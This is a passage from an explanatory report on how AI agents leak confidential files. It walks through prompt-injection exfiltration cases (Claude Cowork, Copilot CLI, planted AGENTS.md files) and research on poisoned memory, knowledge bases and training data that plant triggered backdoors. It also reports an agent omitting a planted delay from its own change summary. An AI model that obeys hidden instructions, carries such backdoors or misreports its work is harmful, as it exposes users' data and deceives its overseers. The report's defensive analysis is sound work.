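Limits like these slow researchers down. On Harvard's cluster, cloud agents may by default handle only public or made-up data, and the Kempner Institute notes that most unpublished research code does not qualify. A student who wants help with an unpublished script has to find out whether her school's contract covers it. She may find it quicker to copy the folder to her own laptop and use a personal subscription. If the folder contains data that a data use agreement restricts to approved systems, copying it breaches the agreement even if no agent reads it.

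Critics of strict limits argue that many people will respond by using unapproved tools. The best evidence from universities is EDUCAUSE's *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education*, a survey of 1,960 staff and faculty in autumn 2025. It found that 56% had used AI tools at work that their institution did not provide, but only 5% said their institution discouraged or prohibited AI. Bans therefore can't explain most of this unofficial use. A shortage of approved tools may explain more of it. Among faculty, 23% said their institution offered none of the tools they wanted, compared with 10% of all respondents. The survey asked about AI in general, not about agents.

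Studies of other workplaces show that people often break AI rules. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a global study of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI against their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing their use of it. These figures don't show that stricter rules cause more violations. Strict rules can also be a response to an incident, as when Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after employees had uploaded source code to a public chatbot.

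Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* reports a survey in which nearly a third of employees said they would keep using AI even if their employer prohibited it and might discipline them. That is a large share, but it also suggests that a ban would deter many others. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, three participants kept AI off their work computers but used it on personal laptops. One described having to choose between using it secretly and being slower. A ban may be harder on these workers than on their sighted colleagues, so people may not all respond to one in the same way.

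Penn's law school has no university-managed agents, according to unofficial guidelines by Polk Wagner, a professor there. Faculty therefore subscribe individually and can claim the cost from their research accounts. Wharton, also at Penn, recommends using ordinary commercial accounts only for low-risk data.

There is stronger evidence that people turn to personal accounts because they lack tools than because data limits are strict. A university can keep its limits and reduce the temptation to use personal accounts by supplying an agent that meets those limits. Harvard provides Claude and ChatGPT through its own login and forbids personal accounts on the cluster. The University of Florida has negotiated licences for Claude and is developing training on agents, according to its *Research Computing Advisory Working Group* (2026).

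For the most restricted data, the agent's model would have to run on the university's own machines. PhysioNet strongly recommends local models, and ICPSR accepts isolated ones. Arizona already lets researchers run open models on its clusters, but its ban on autonomous workflows also covers agents built on those models, even if the agents send nothing to an outside company.

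## Claude Cowork: a document that made the agent send out a user's files

When Claude Code printed 20 rows of hospital records, the rows went to Anthropic, a company the researcher had at least chosen. An attacker can use a hidden instruction to make an agent send a file to someone its user has never heard of. A security firm showed this with Claude Cowork two days after its release.

### The release and the demonstration

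Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January 2026, at first only to subscribers on its $100 and $200 monthly plans (Willison, 2026). Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* reports that Anthropic's announcement described a worker giving Cowork a folder and having it reorganise downloads or build a spreadsheet. The company also warned about prompt injection and called agent safety "still an active area of development in the industry".

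On 14 January, the security firm PromptArmor published a demonstration. According to PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, it went like this:

1. A user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property files, including appraisals and loan estimates.
2. She uploads a document she found online. It looks like a "skill", a file that teaches Claude how to do a particular kind of work, but it also contains text too small and faint for her to see.
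3. She asks Cowork to analyse her files using the skill.
4. Claude reads the document and follows the hidden text, which tells it to upload her largest file to Anthropic's file storage service, under the attacker's account.
5. The attacker opens that account and finds her loan estimate, which contains financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers.

Cowork never asked for approval. PromptArmor ran this version on Claude Haiku, a small model. In a second test, PromptArmor got Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, to upload customer records after a developer added a malicious guide to a project. The tests show that the attack was possible, but PromptArmor gives no success rate for either model.

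### The earlier report and Anthropic's response

Johann Rehberger, who later broke Claude Code's auto mode, had found the same weakness in Anthropic's Claude chatbot three months earlier. Anthropic had recently let the chatbot run code with network access. By default, it could reach only a short list of sites, mostly for downloading programming software. The first entry was Anthropic's own API, and Rehberger realised that an attacker could have an account there too.

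In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger describes a document that made Claude save the user's last conversation to a file and upload it to Rehberger's account. The model refused many versions of the hidden instruction before he found one that worked reliably. SecurityWeek noted that the attack needed network access, which some plans had on by default.

Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report within an hour because it classed the problem as a model safety issue, which its programme for security flaws did not cover. Five days later the company confirmed that such reports were in scope and that it should not have closed this one. As a fix, Rehberger suggested letting Claude's sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

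Cowork came out in January with the same weakness, even though Anthropic had known about it since October. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* points out that Anthropic had boasted of building Cowork in a week and a half, and questions whether security got enough attention. Haste could explain why Cowork inherited the flaw.

Apostol's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (2026) reported on 16 January that Anthropic planned to update the virtual machine, a simulated computer in which Cowork ran its code. The update would limit access to sensitive folders and change how Cowork interacted with the API. The only report that this happened is a personal blog post, rentierdigital's *Claude Cowork Steals Your Files* (2026), which dates a partial fix to mid-February and describes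 the underlying problem as unsolved.

Cowork has changed a good deal since then. On individual plans, new tasks have run on Anthropic's servers since 6 October 2026. Anthropic now scans untrusted content for injected instructions before it reaches the model, and in automatic mode Claude reviews each action before taking it. Anthropic does not mention the upload flaw or a fix for it on its safety page, but it warns there that the chance of a successful attack is still "non-zero".

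### How a permitted address became the way out

The virtual machine blocked almost every outside address, and the block worked as designed. It checked where each request was going but not whose account would receive the contents. That depends on a key, a password-like code sent with the request, and the hidden text supplied the attacker's key. The file therefore went to an approved company but was stored in the attacker's account there.

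This completed the lethal trifecta: the agent had private files, a stranger's document, and a way to send the files out through a site on the permitted list, which Anthropic had meant as a safeguard. In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Willison (2026) called the method a "creative workaround".

The same trick could work with any permitted site where strangers can open accounts. Rehberger thought it quite possible that other addresses on Anthropic's list allowed similar attacks. A firm that lets its agents contact only one file-sharing service may have the same problem, unless it also controls which accounts the agents can use there.

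The attack also undermines the common practice of protecting confidentiality by approving a provider and trusting its contract. Anthropic was the only company that received the loan estimate, so an administrator who checked which addresses Cowork contacted would have found nothing unusual. The contract might forbid Anthropic to disclose a customer's files, but the attacker did not need Anthropic to disclose anything, because the file was in his own account.

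### Following every rule about pasting

PromptArmor's imaginary user could have followed the older rules for lawyers, reviewers and researchers and still have lost the file.

| Rule written for prompting | What happened |
|---|---|
| Don't paste or upload confidential text | She uploaded only the skill document, which wasn't confidential |
| Remove names from the prompt | Her request contained none |
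| Use only a provider you have checked | Only Anthropic received the file |
| Review the output before relying on it | The file had gone before she could read the analysis |
| Declare that you used AI | She could do so truthfully, without knowing about the theft |

Rules about access work better here. Under the Kempner Institute's wording, the user would have asked whether she could "point a cloud agent at" the folder before connecting it. The Kansas judge in Tillman's case would probably have counted the connection as a submission. But such a rule might allow the connection if her firm had a suitable contract with Anthropic, and it would then offer no protection against the attacker.

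To stop this attack, a rule would have to cover the harmless-looking document as well as the confidential ones. For example, a firm could forbid staff from opening a stranger's document in any session that can reach client files. There was little reason to cover such documents in rules for chatbots, because those rules were meant to control what users gave away, and the skill document wasn't secret.

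### Anthropic's advice on sensitive files

Anthropic advises Cowork users to avoid giving it access to "local files with sensitive information, like financial documents". PromptArmor objected that Anthropic was also encouraging people to organise their desktops with Cowork. The folder of 200 files is an example of this conflict. An invoice is a financial document, so a user who took the advice literally could not ask Cowork to sort her invoices.

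Still, Anthropic has good reasons for the advice. It explains on its safety page that the damage from an attack or a mistake depends almost entirely on what Claude can read and what it may do. The company can train its models and screen their actions, but it can't know which of a user's files would hurt someone if they leaked. Keeping a file out of Claude's reach protects it even from attacks that nobody has invented yet, and also keeps it from being sent to Anthropic during ordinary work. Anthropic suggests giving Claude a separate working folder, which applies the principle of least privilege. This is the right advice for a professional who has only a few confidential files and knows where they are.

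Anthropic's advice to monitor the agent is less convincing. In January it told users to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection", and Willison objected that this was unfair to people who don't program. The Decoder made a similar point by comparing the attack with phishing, which people can learn to recognise. Margaret Cunningham of the security firm Darktrace told Apostol that people with technical skills know how to isolate an agent or avoid risky connections, but Cowork is aimed at people who usually don't.

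Anthropic has since made this advice more specific. It now says that users needn't check every command, but should stop the task if Claude opens files or websites they didn't mention. Watching for these signs wouldn't have helped much in PromptArmor's demonstration, because the stolen file was in the folder the user had asked Cowork to analyse and the only address involved belonged to Anthropic. The user could have found the upload by expanding the details of a command, if she had known to look there and understood what it showed.

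Users can also limit which sites Cowork may contact, but according to the safety page, these limits don't apply to web search, the web fetch tool, or services connected through MCP. Gal Moyal of Noma Security, whom Apostol also quotes, warned that an attacker could use such connections to send emails or publish posts in the user's name. Anyone relying on the network setting to stop client files from being sent out has to check each of those connections separately.

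### GitHub Copilot CLI

In October 2026 the security firm Adversa AI published a similar attack on GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that developers run from the command line. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) describes the test. A developer running Copilot in autopilot mode, in which it works without stopping for approval, asked it to read one web page. The page contained hidden instructions, scrambled so that safety filters could not read them. Copilot unscrambled the instructions and followed them.

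Within 28 seconds, the attacker's server had received the type of file many projects use to store passwords and keys for their live systems. Nothing on the developer's screen showed that a file had been sent. The Cowork user had added a stranger's document to her session, but this developer had only asked about a web page. A stolen password can also expose more than a stolen document, because it may open a database the agent never read.

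One model carried out the attack in 50% of attempts, and two others refused. Heaton doesn't give the number of attempts, so the rate is a rough guide at best. If it is right, the attack would succeed against about half of the developers whose sessions ran on that model.

Copilot can also select the model automatically. According to Adversa, a developer who leaves the setting on "Auto" does not see which model she gets. This is awkward for institutions that approve AI tools by product name. Even Minnesota's reviews of new model versions would not solve this, because two sessions on the same afternoon could use different models, and one might resist an attack that the other does not. An author who declared that she used "GitHub Copilot" would not tell readers which model she used, and she might not know.

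### Who is responsible?

GitHub declined to treat Adversa's finding as a vulnerability, on the grounds that the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content. This has some logic, since the developer asked Copilot to read the page and had turned on a mode that skips approval. GitHub also has no obvious line of faulty code to correct, because a model's tendency to follow what it reads is a general weakness of the technology.

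But developers routinely read unfamiliar web pages, and Copilot is partly meant to help with that. The developer could not have seen the danger by looking at the page first. People also visit untrusted pages in web browsers, and if a page could take files from a visitor's computer, the browser's maker would treat that as a serious flaw and fix it. GitHub's argument would be stronger if users had a practical way to tell which content to trust.

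Other vendors have given similar answers:

| Report | Vendor | Response |
|---|---|---|
| File uploads from Claude, October 2025 | Anthropic | Out of scope, then in scope five days later |
| Injection in Copilot Chat, October 2025 | Microsoft | Fits the intended design of "workspace trust" |
| Malware through Copilot CLI | GitHub | A known issue without significant security risk |
| Misleading approval screens, May 2026 | OpenAI | A false positive, because the user approves the command |
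| Projects that start their own tools | Anthropic | Accepting the folder-trust prompt is consent to the project's whole configuration |
| Secrets sent from Copilot CLI, October 2026 | GitHub | The user chose the untrusted content |

The Microsoft reply comes from Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, and the earlier GitHub reply comes from PromptArmor's *GitHub Copilot CLI downloads and executes malware*. GitHub confirmed PromptArmor's finding but concluded that it didn't need to act, though it might tighten the feature later. Adversa AI reports Anthropic's view of the folder-trust prompt, which users see when they first open a project.

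Most of these answers rely on consent, but the dispute over approval screens shows that users can approve a command without knowing what it will do. Adversa AI (2026) found that a user could approve what looked like an ordinary file copy while the command overwrote the agent's settings. OpenAI replied that the user had approved the command. Adversa objected that the user had approved something other than what happened. Anthropic also rejected the report, but then changed its approval screen to show the file's real destination, which suggests that it saw some merit in the complaint.

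A vendor that rejects such a report is deciding only what it will fix and whether the researcher qualifies for a reward, not who owes the client an explanation or pays for the harm. Anthropic states on its safety page that users are responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including the data it accesses. This changes little for a lawyer or a reviewer, because she owed the duty of confidentiality before she installed the product and can't transfer it to a software company.

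Employers and universities also share responsibility, since they choose and configure the products. Heaton advises them to keep live passwords off developers' computers, give agents their own narrower credentials, pick a specific model, and turn on approval prompts whenever an agent reads something the firm didn't write. Heaton adds that clients can fairly ask what a firm's AI tools can access. Some protections are available only to organisations. Anthropic's Enterprise plan, for instance, lets an organisation have skills scanned for malicious content when someone installs them, an option individual subscribers don't have.

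It makes most sense to hold each party responsible for what only it can do. Only Anthropic could have tied uploads to the user's own account, a fix Rehberger had suggested to it in October. An employer can forbid unattended modes on computers that hold client files. Only the user knows that three of her 200 files are confidential. On this view, Anthropic's advice to keep sensitive files away is reasonable, but it does not excuse the company for leaving a known route open.

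### How often the attacks worked in 2024 and 2025

GitHub's claim of no significant risk depends partly on how often such attacks succeed. In *Whispers in the Machine*, Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024) measured how often they extract confidential information. They built ten agents from six openly available models and gave them simulated email, notes, a calendar and cloud storage. They put a secret in one of these tools, told the agent never to reveal it, and planted an attack in the same tool or another. Then a simulated user asked an ordinary question, such as what a calendar entry was about.

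The study covered 20 combinations of tools and 14 kinds of attack, with 100 attempts per combination. Every agent leaked the secret in at least some attempts. As a baseline, Evertz and colleagues simply asked for the secret, which worked 1–7% of the time on most models and 39% on the larger version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The planted attacks raised these rates by a factor of 1.3 to 8. Defences such as marking outside text or filtering suspicious input lowered the rates by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7, but the most vulnerable agent still leaked the secret in 24% of attempts.

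In a trial by Evertz and colleagues that closely resembles the Cowork case, an email told the agent to find a password in the user's Google Drive and send it to the attacker. This worked 198 times out of 200. They also compared models with and without tools. The larger Llama model revealed a secret in 22% of attacks when the secret was in its own instructions, and in 63% when it was in a tool the model could open.

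The main experiment counted a secret as leaked if it appeared in the agent's answer, which an attacker would not always see. But it counted only exact copies, so it would have missed a paraphrase. The models are also old. The study first appeared in February 2024, and its agents run on models from that year, although the current version cites research from 2025.

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial coding products, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, with the models of May 2025. They put 314 attacks into files of coding advice like those developers download from the internet, and let the products run commands without approval. Between 41% and 84% of the attacks got the editor to run a malicious command, depending on the product, model and project. Of the 45 attacks meant to make Cursor send data out, 25 succeeded. The researchers counted partly completed commands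 as successes, but about 90% of the successful attacks in a sample they checked by hand had run in full.

Both products could run the same two models, which makes it possible to separate the model from the program around it:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded in Cursor | Attacks that succeeded in Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 41% |

Gemini was the more vulnerable model in Cursor but the less vulnerable one in Copilot, so testing a model on its own is a poor guide to how safe a particular agent will be.

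Liu and colleagues also tested 20 attacks with each of five different developer requests. Between 17 and 19 attacks succeeded for each request, even when the request had nothing to do with the file that contained the attack. The experiment is small, but it matters for rules written for prompting because it shows that a user can word her request carefully and have almost no effect on whether an attack succeeds.

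### What has improved in 2026

The strongest evidence of progress is Trajectory Labs' test for Anthropic, in which none of 720 attempts against Claude models in auto mode succeeded. A year earlier, the lowest success rate that Liu and colleagues found for any product was 41%. The tests differ in design, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Two of the models in Adversa's Copilot test also refused an attack that its designers had disguised with some care.

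If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, or one in 240. The attempts came from 72 scenarios, so they were not fully independent and the uncertainty is greater.

Attackers can also change their methods after reading about a defence. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that Rehberger's attack on auto mode in Claude Code with Opus 5 worked in 60–80% of runs, depending on the variant. Willison calls Rehberger one of the most credible researchers in the field. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes another attack from 2026, which used text scattered through a software library to take over Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex while they checked that library for security problems.

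These figures don't contradict the 720 failures. Trajectory Labs started with a set of attacks and counted how many worked, while Rehberger looked for an attack that worked and then counted how often it succeeded. Trajectory Labs' figure is a better guide to an agent's chances against familiar attacks, and Rehberger's to its chances against a determined attacker. The Next Web reports that Rehberger concluded users should rely on isolation by the operating system and control of outgoing network traffic rather than on the model's judgment.

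An office worker whose agent faces only well-known attacks is probably much safer than she would have been in 2025. But if a law firm holds documents about an unannounced takeover, someone might spend weeks devising an attack just to get them. The firm should assume that such an attack could work when it decides what its agents may open.

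## Planted instruction files and poisoned data

In the attacks on Cowork and Copilot, the user gave the agent the document or web page that contained the hidden instructions. An attacker can also plant instructions where the agent looks without being asked. On 22 October 2026, a security firm reported that it had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a malicious software package. According to Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, the agent was following a plain text file in the customer's Downloads folder, and nobody knew how the file got there.

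### The file in the Downloads folder

Coding agents read instruction files so that developers don't have to repeat themselves. A developer saves instructions, such as how to run the tests or which tools to use, in the project's folder as AGENTS.md for Codex or CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. The agent reads the file when it starts and treats it as guidance from its user. This is reasonable in a project folder because the developer usually knows what the folder contains.

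The Downloads folder is different because websites can add files to it. A web page can start a download without a click and set the file's name and contents. Operating systems won't run a downloaded program until the user approves it, but they don't apply this check to plain text. An agent that starts in the folder follows the text as if its user had written it.

People start agents in the Downloads folder to organise it or to work on something they have just downloaded, according to one of Forever's researchers, cited by the security engineer Marc David in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (2026). The professional with 200 files might do the same if her invoices arrive through a browser. Moving them to a subfolder of Downloads might not protect her, because Claude Code also reads any AGENTS.md in the folders above the one where it starts, unless a CLAUDE.md is there, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md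 im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026).

Forever saw only part of the attack happen to a customer and reproduced the rest itself:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A website saves the file in Downloads | Forever demonstrated it, but doesn't know whether the customer's file arrived this way |
| An agent reads the file and tries to install the package | Forever observed it on the customer's machine |
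| The malicious package runs | Forever ran it once, on an isolated virtual machine |
| An agent hands over its user's login | Forever demonstrated it with a file that its researchers wrote |

The customer's file looked like routine engineering guidelines, with the instruction near the end to install the package. In Forever's tests, Codex ran the planted command in more than 90% of attempts. It also changed computer-wide settings, so every later Codex session would run the command too, whichever folder the user opened.

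Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that Claude Code was harder to fool. The researchers wrote a file that presented a small settings change as a switch to the company's internal gateway. About half the time, Claude Code made the change, which sent its requests to the researchers' server instead of Anthropic's. Each request carried the user's login token, which gives access to that user's account.

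Forever emphasises the stolen token, but the rest of the request matters more for a confidentiality duty, because it includes the text of the files the agent has opened. If the professional used Claude Code in that folder again a week later, a stranger would receive her files while she believed she was using a provider she had checked.

Forever, which sells monitoring for AI agents, reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. The company has an interest in making the danger look common. Its customers are also companies, and one careless employee could be enough for a company to be counted in that half.

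### How the vendors responded

According to *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code*, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commented on the research, though both already advise users to start agents in a project's own folder. Forever wrote that there is "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed.

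The vendors could do more to protect users from planted instruction files. Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in trusted folders, but Markovic reports that Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. OpenAI could make an exception for Downloads. Either vendor could also have its agent ask the user before following an instruction file that is new or has changed since her last session. Developers who keep such files in their projects would lose little.

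Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes how Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI remember that a user has approved a folder. That approval then covers every later change to the folder's files, no matter who makes it. Mindgard reported this to three vendors in February 2026, and all three turned down the complaint and closed the reports.

### Four places where an attacker can plant material

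An agent relies on instruction files and other sources, which differ in who can write to them and in how hard it is to remove what an attacker has left there.

| Place | Who can write there | How long the poison lasts | How it could cause a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction files and skills | Project contributors, authors of add-ons, sometimes a website | Until someone removes the file and reverses any settings the agent changed | The agent follows an instruction to send files out |
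| A searchable knowledge base | Anyone whose documents or messages it includes | Until someone finds and deletes the entry | A search brings the planted text into a session that also contains confidential files |
| The agent's memory | The agent, and so indirectly anyone whose text it reads | Until someone corrects the notes | A false note directs later work to the wrong recipient |
| Training data | People who publish online, data suppliers, publishers of models | As long as anyone uses the model | An ordinary-looking word or file name sets off the transfer |

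### Instruction files and skills

Several demonstrations show that a planted file can cause a leak. Prompt Security used an AGENTS.md file to get an agent in the code editor VS Code to email internal data outside the organisation. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports on tests with README files, which explain how to install a project. Hidden instructions in these files made agents send sensitive data to outside servers in up to 85% of cases. That is the highest rate in the tests, so the typical rate may be much lower.

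Software can also plant the instruction file. NVIDIA showed that a compromised code library, once installed, can write an AGENTS.md file for Codex. In the demonstration, the agent added a five-minute delay to a developer's program and left this out of its summary of the changes. According to daily.dev, OpenAI concluded that the risk was not much greater than that of any compromised library. That is partly fair, since the attacker can already run code on the machine. NVIDIA's example involved no leak, but it shows the risk of relying on an agent's own account of what it did, as an author might when writing an AI-use disclosure.

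Skills work in much the same way, as PromptArmor's attack on Cowork showed. Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn AI coding agents can be manipulated through hidden skill files* (2026) reports a concern that traditional security products were not designed to monitor this kind of risk. Google Cloud describes a real case involving a related type of file, a project configuration file presented as part of a coding challenge. Opening the project could make a computer download and run an attacker's code. Security scanners missed the file for several days, and Google has since linked it to a known attacker.

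An attacker can sometimes exploit an instruction file without changing it. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a study of 8,265 guidance files that large companies and defence contractors publish on their websites for AI systems. Of these files, 120 pointed to a software package or web domain that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of these names and put harmless test packages there. Within an hour, a machine had run one and contacted their server. A company could check every line of its own guidance file and still miss this risk, because it arises from a name being unregistered.

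### Knowledge bases

Many organisations let an agent search a collection of documents, such as a staff handbook or past support requests. The agent retrieves the passages that best match its task and adds them to its context window. Staff may think of the collection as internal even when outsiders can write to part of it.

The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes an attack through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. An outsider submits a false report containing a command, formatted to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. When a developer asks an agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent finds the report and runs the command. The security firm Tenet says the attack worked on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, with an 85% success rate. This shows that an outsider can take control of the agent. The agent could then leak data, but that would be a further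 step.

An attacker can also make planted text appear only in certain searches. *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) describes AgentPoison, a method in which the agent retrieves the malicious examples only if the request contains a trigger phrase. In a law firm, the phrase might be one client's name. An administrator who tested the knowledge base with ordinary questions would probably never see the malicious examples.

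### Memory

A hidden line in an invoice among the 200 files could make the agent save a false note, for example that the accountant wants copies of all contracts sent to a new address. The agent may act on the note months later, when its user asks it to prepare her accounts. She would see a plausible instruction in the agent's notes, with no sign that it came from the invoice.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) studies a more drastic form of self-written notes, in which agents rewrite their own instructions and tools. The attacker controls only a benchmark, a set of test tasks that the agent uses to measure its progress. The agent attempts the tasks, looks at where it failed, edits its instructions and tools, and tries again, but the underlying language model doesn't change.

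The poisoned benchmark had five tasks that involved fetching data over a secure connection. These connections use certificates to prove that a server is what it claims to be. The test servers all had certificates that a careful program should reject, so an agent could pass only by switching off the certificate check. Roesner and Kohno then gave the evolved agents ten ordinary tasks, three times each, in which the check should have stayed on.

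Two of the three systems the researchers tested, SICA and Hyperagents, needed no changes for the attack to work. In all five poisoned runs, these agents switched off the check in 30 out of 30 solutions. After training on a clean version of the benchmark, they never switched it off. The third system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, has a built-in instruction to avoid improvements that suit only one benchmark. The attack worked on it only after the researchers changed that instruction, and then with only one of three models.

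They also tried to remove the habit by letting one contaminated agent from each system continue to improve itself on other benchmarks. The table shows how many of 30 solutions were insecure afterwards.

| Further training on | Modified Darwin Gödel Machine | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned benchmark | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| A clean version of it | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
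| A benchmark designed to remove this habit | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last benchmark helped much, but its designers already knew what the poison was, which a victim usually wouldn't. SICA also has a committee of three AI reviewers check each proposed change. The committee approved the insecure instructions because they raised the agent's score.

This experiment shows insecure code rather than a breach of confidentiality. Someone who could intercept the connection might read what the program sent, but Roesner and Kohno did not test that.

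### Training data that makes an agent leak

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that poisoned training data can make an agent leak information. Developers often train a cheaper agent on recordings of a more capable one. Boisvert and colleagues added recordings in which the agent encountered a trigger, such as a harmless-looking label hidden in a web page, and sent the user's information to an outside server. They then tested the trained agents on simulated customer service and web browsing tasks.

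In the customer service test, the clean training set had 4,000 examples. Adding 40 poisoned examples had no effect, and 80 caused leaks in 1% of tasks, but 100 caused leaks in 97%. In the web test, about 450 poisoned examples among 45,000 were enough to cause leaks in 99% of tasks. The poisoned agents did their normal work as well as agents trained on clean data, so a developer who measured only performance would not have noticed the poisoning.

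The attacker doesn't need access to the training set. In another version of the experiment, Boisvert and colleagues put a hidden instruction in web pages and tool results that the more capable agent would come across while making the recordings. That agent sometimes obeyed, and the cheaper agent learned from its example, so an ordinary prompt injection became a lasting weakness in a different agent. Training raised the instruction's success rate against the cheaper agent from 17% to 100% in customer service tasks and from 41% to 92% in web tasks.

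Screening the data did not solve the problem. The best of four AI filters caught 69% of the poisoned web examples from this second experiment, with no false alarms. It missed more than 370, and the researchers had found that about 225 could have some effect. Further training on clean data did not remove the behavior either.

The tests used fairly small open models from 2024, and a large AI company may screen its data better. The agents also needed a tool that could send information out, so blocking outbound access would have prevented this particular leak.

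*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes a subtler attack. Poisoned examples teach a model to forward the user's prompt to an attacker's address and work the reply into its answer. The user still receives a normal answer. The developer may then unknowingly strengthen this behavior through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

### File names as triggers

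An attacker can also act much earlier, by poisoning the web text that developers use to train a model from scratch. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained three small models on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% was poison. The most effective poison was ordinary-looking documents, such as notes on a software change, that presented a malicious command as the normal one to run in certain folders. The researchers then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data.

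The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily occur on a computer at Anthropic. For 93% of the test requests, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. The rate for a single attempt would be lower, but an agent in daily use makes many attempts. The figure for the smallest model was 13%, so larger models were more vulnerable. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command.

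Hu and colleagues measured whether the agent issued a command that would let an attacker run code on the computer. They did not measure whether files leaked, though an attacker with that much control could take any file the user can open. The trigger is the most worrying part for someone with a confidentiality duty, because the name of her own folder is enough to set off the attack, even if she never opens a stranger's document. An attacker might be able to use a client's name in the same way.

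Planting a 0.1% share would take some effort, since that is 100 million tokens. But the attack still worked occasionally at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, roughly the length of four novels.

### Poison that works only when diluted

Training a test model on poisoned data and looking for bad behaviour can fail to reveal the poisoning, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, a new copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

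Clarke and colleagues explain this by what the model can tell apart. In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always occur together, and training tends to link the German to the task. The clean lists show the same task without German, so the name becomes the better explanation. In a simplified version of their formula, for clean lists that match the poisoned ones, the share of the behaviour that the model picks up is

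1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + n))

where p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the share for 5,000 poisoned examples is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean examples. They chose these values to illustrate the idea, so the resemblance to the measured 72% is not strong evidence for the formula.

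The effect also occurred with behaviour worse than answering in German. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating at tasks, each with an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. When the model was trained on the cheating examples alone, 7% of its answers to general questions given with that instruction were harmful or otherwise misaligned. When four fifths of the training examples were clean, the figure rose to 16%.

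None of these experiments involved a leak, and the language models were small. The results still matter for a company that buys training data, because it could test a supplier's data separately, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing that data with its own.

### Who can change what the agent trusts

Rules about what a user gives a tool don't cover who can change the material the tool relies on. The professional who starts an agent in Downloads may follow every rule written for prompting and still lose her files, like the Cowork user in PromptArmor's demonstration. Unlike that user, she didn't choose the file containing the instructions or know it was there.

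Even the better rules about access, such as the Kempner Institute's advice on where to point a cloud agent, mainly concern what the agent can read. To guard against planted files, a firm also has to ask who can write to the sources its agent relies on. A folder of client files that only two lawyers can change is much safer from planted files than a shared drive to which clients upload documents, even if both hold equally sensitive material. Firms can check who has write access to folders and knowledge bases by looking at their existing permissions, but for a model's training data they have to rely on the company that trained it.

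Checking an agent's work one session at a time can also miss the cause of a leak. Suppose the professional uses Claude Code in Downloads on Monday, and a planted file makes it change where it sends its requests. On Tuesday she finds and deletes the file, but the changed setting remains. On Friday she asks the agent to sort her invoices in the same folder, and their contents go to the attacker. Friday's transcript lists only genuine invoices and contains no hidden instruction.

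To find the cause, she would have to read Monday's transcript before Claude Code deletes it, or notice the changed setting. She would then have to correct the setting and replace her login token, since a stolen token keeps working after the file is gone. If the cause was poisoned training data, no transcript would contain it.

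## Leaks that need no hidden instruction

Agents expose confidential information even while doing ordinary work for honest users, so someone who searches an agent's transcripts for planted text after a leak may find none. The Singapore government's AI safety institute points out in *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* that researchers have studied such leaks less than attacks like prompt injection.

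### A survey of 290 public reports

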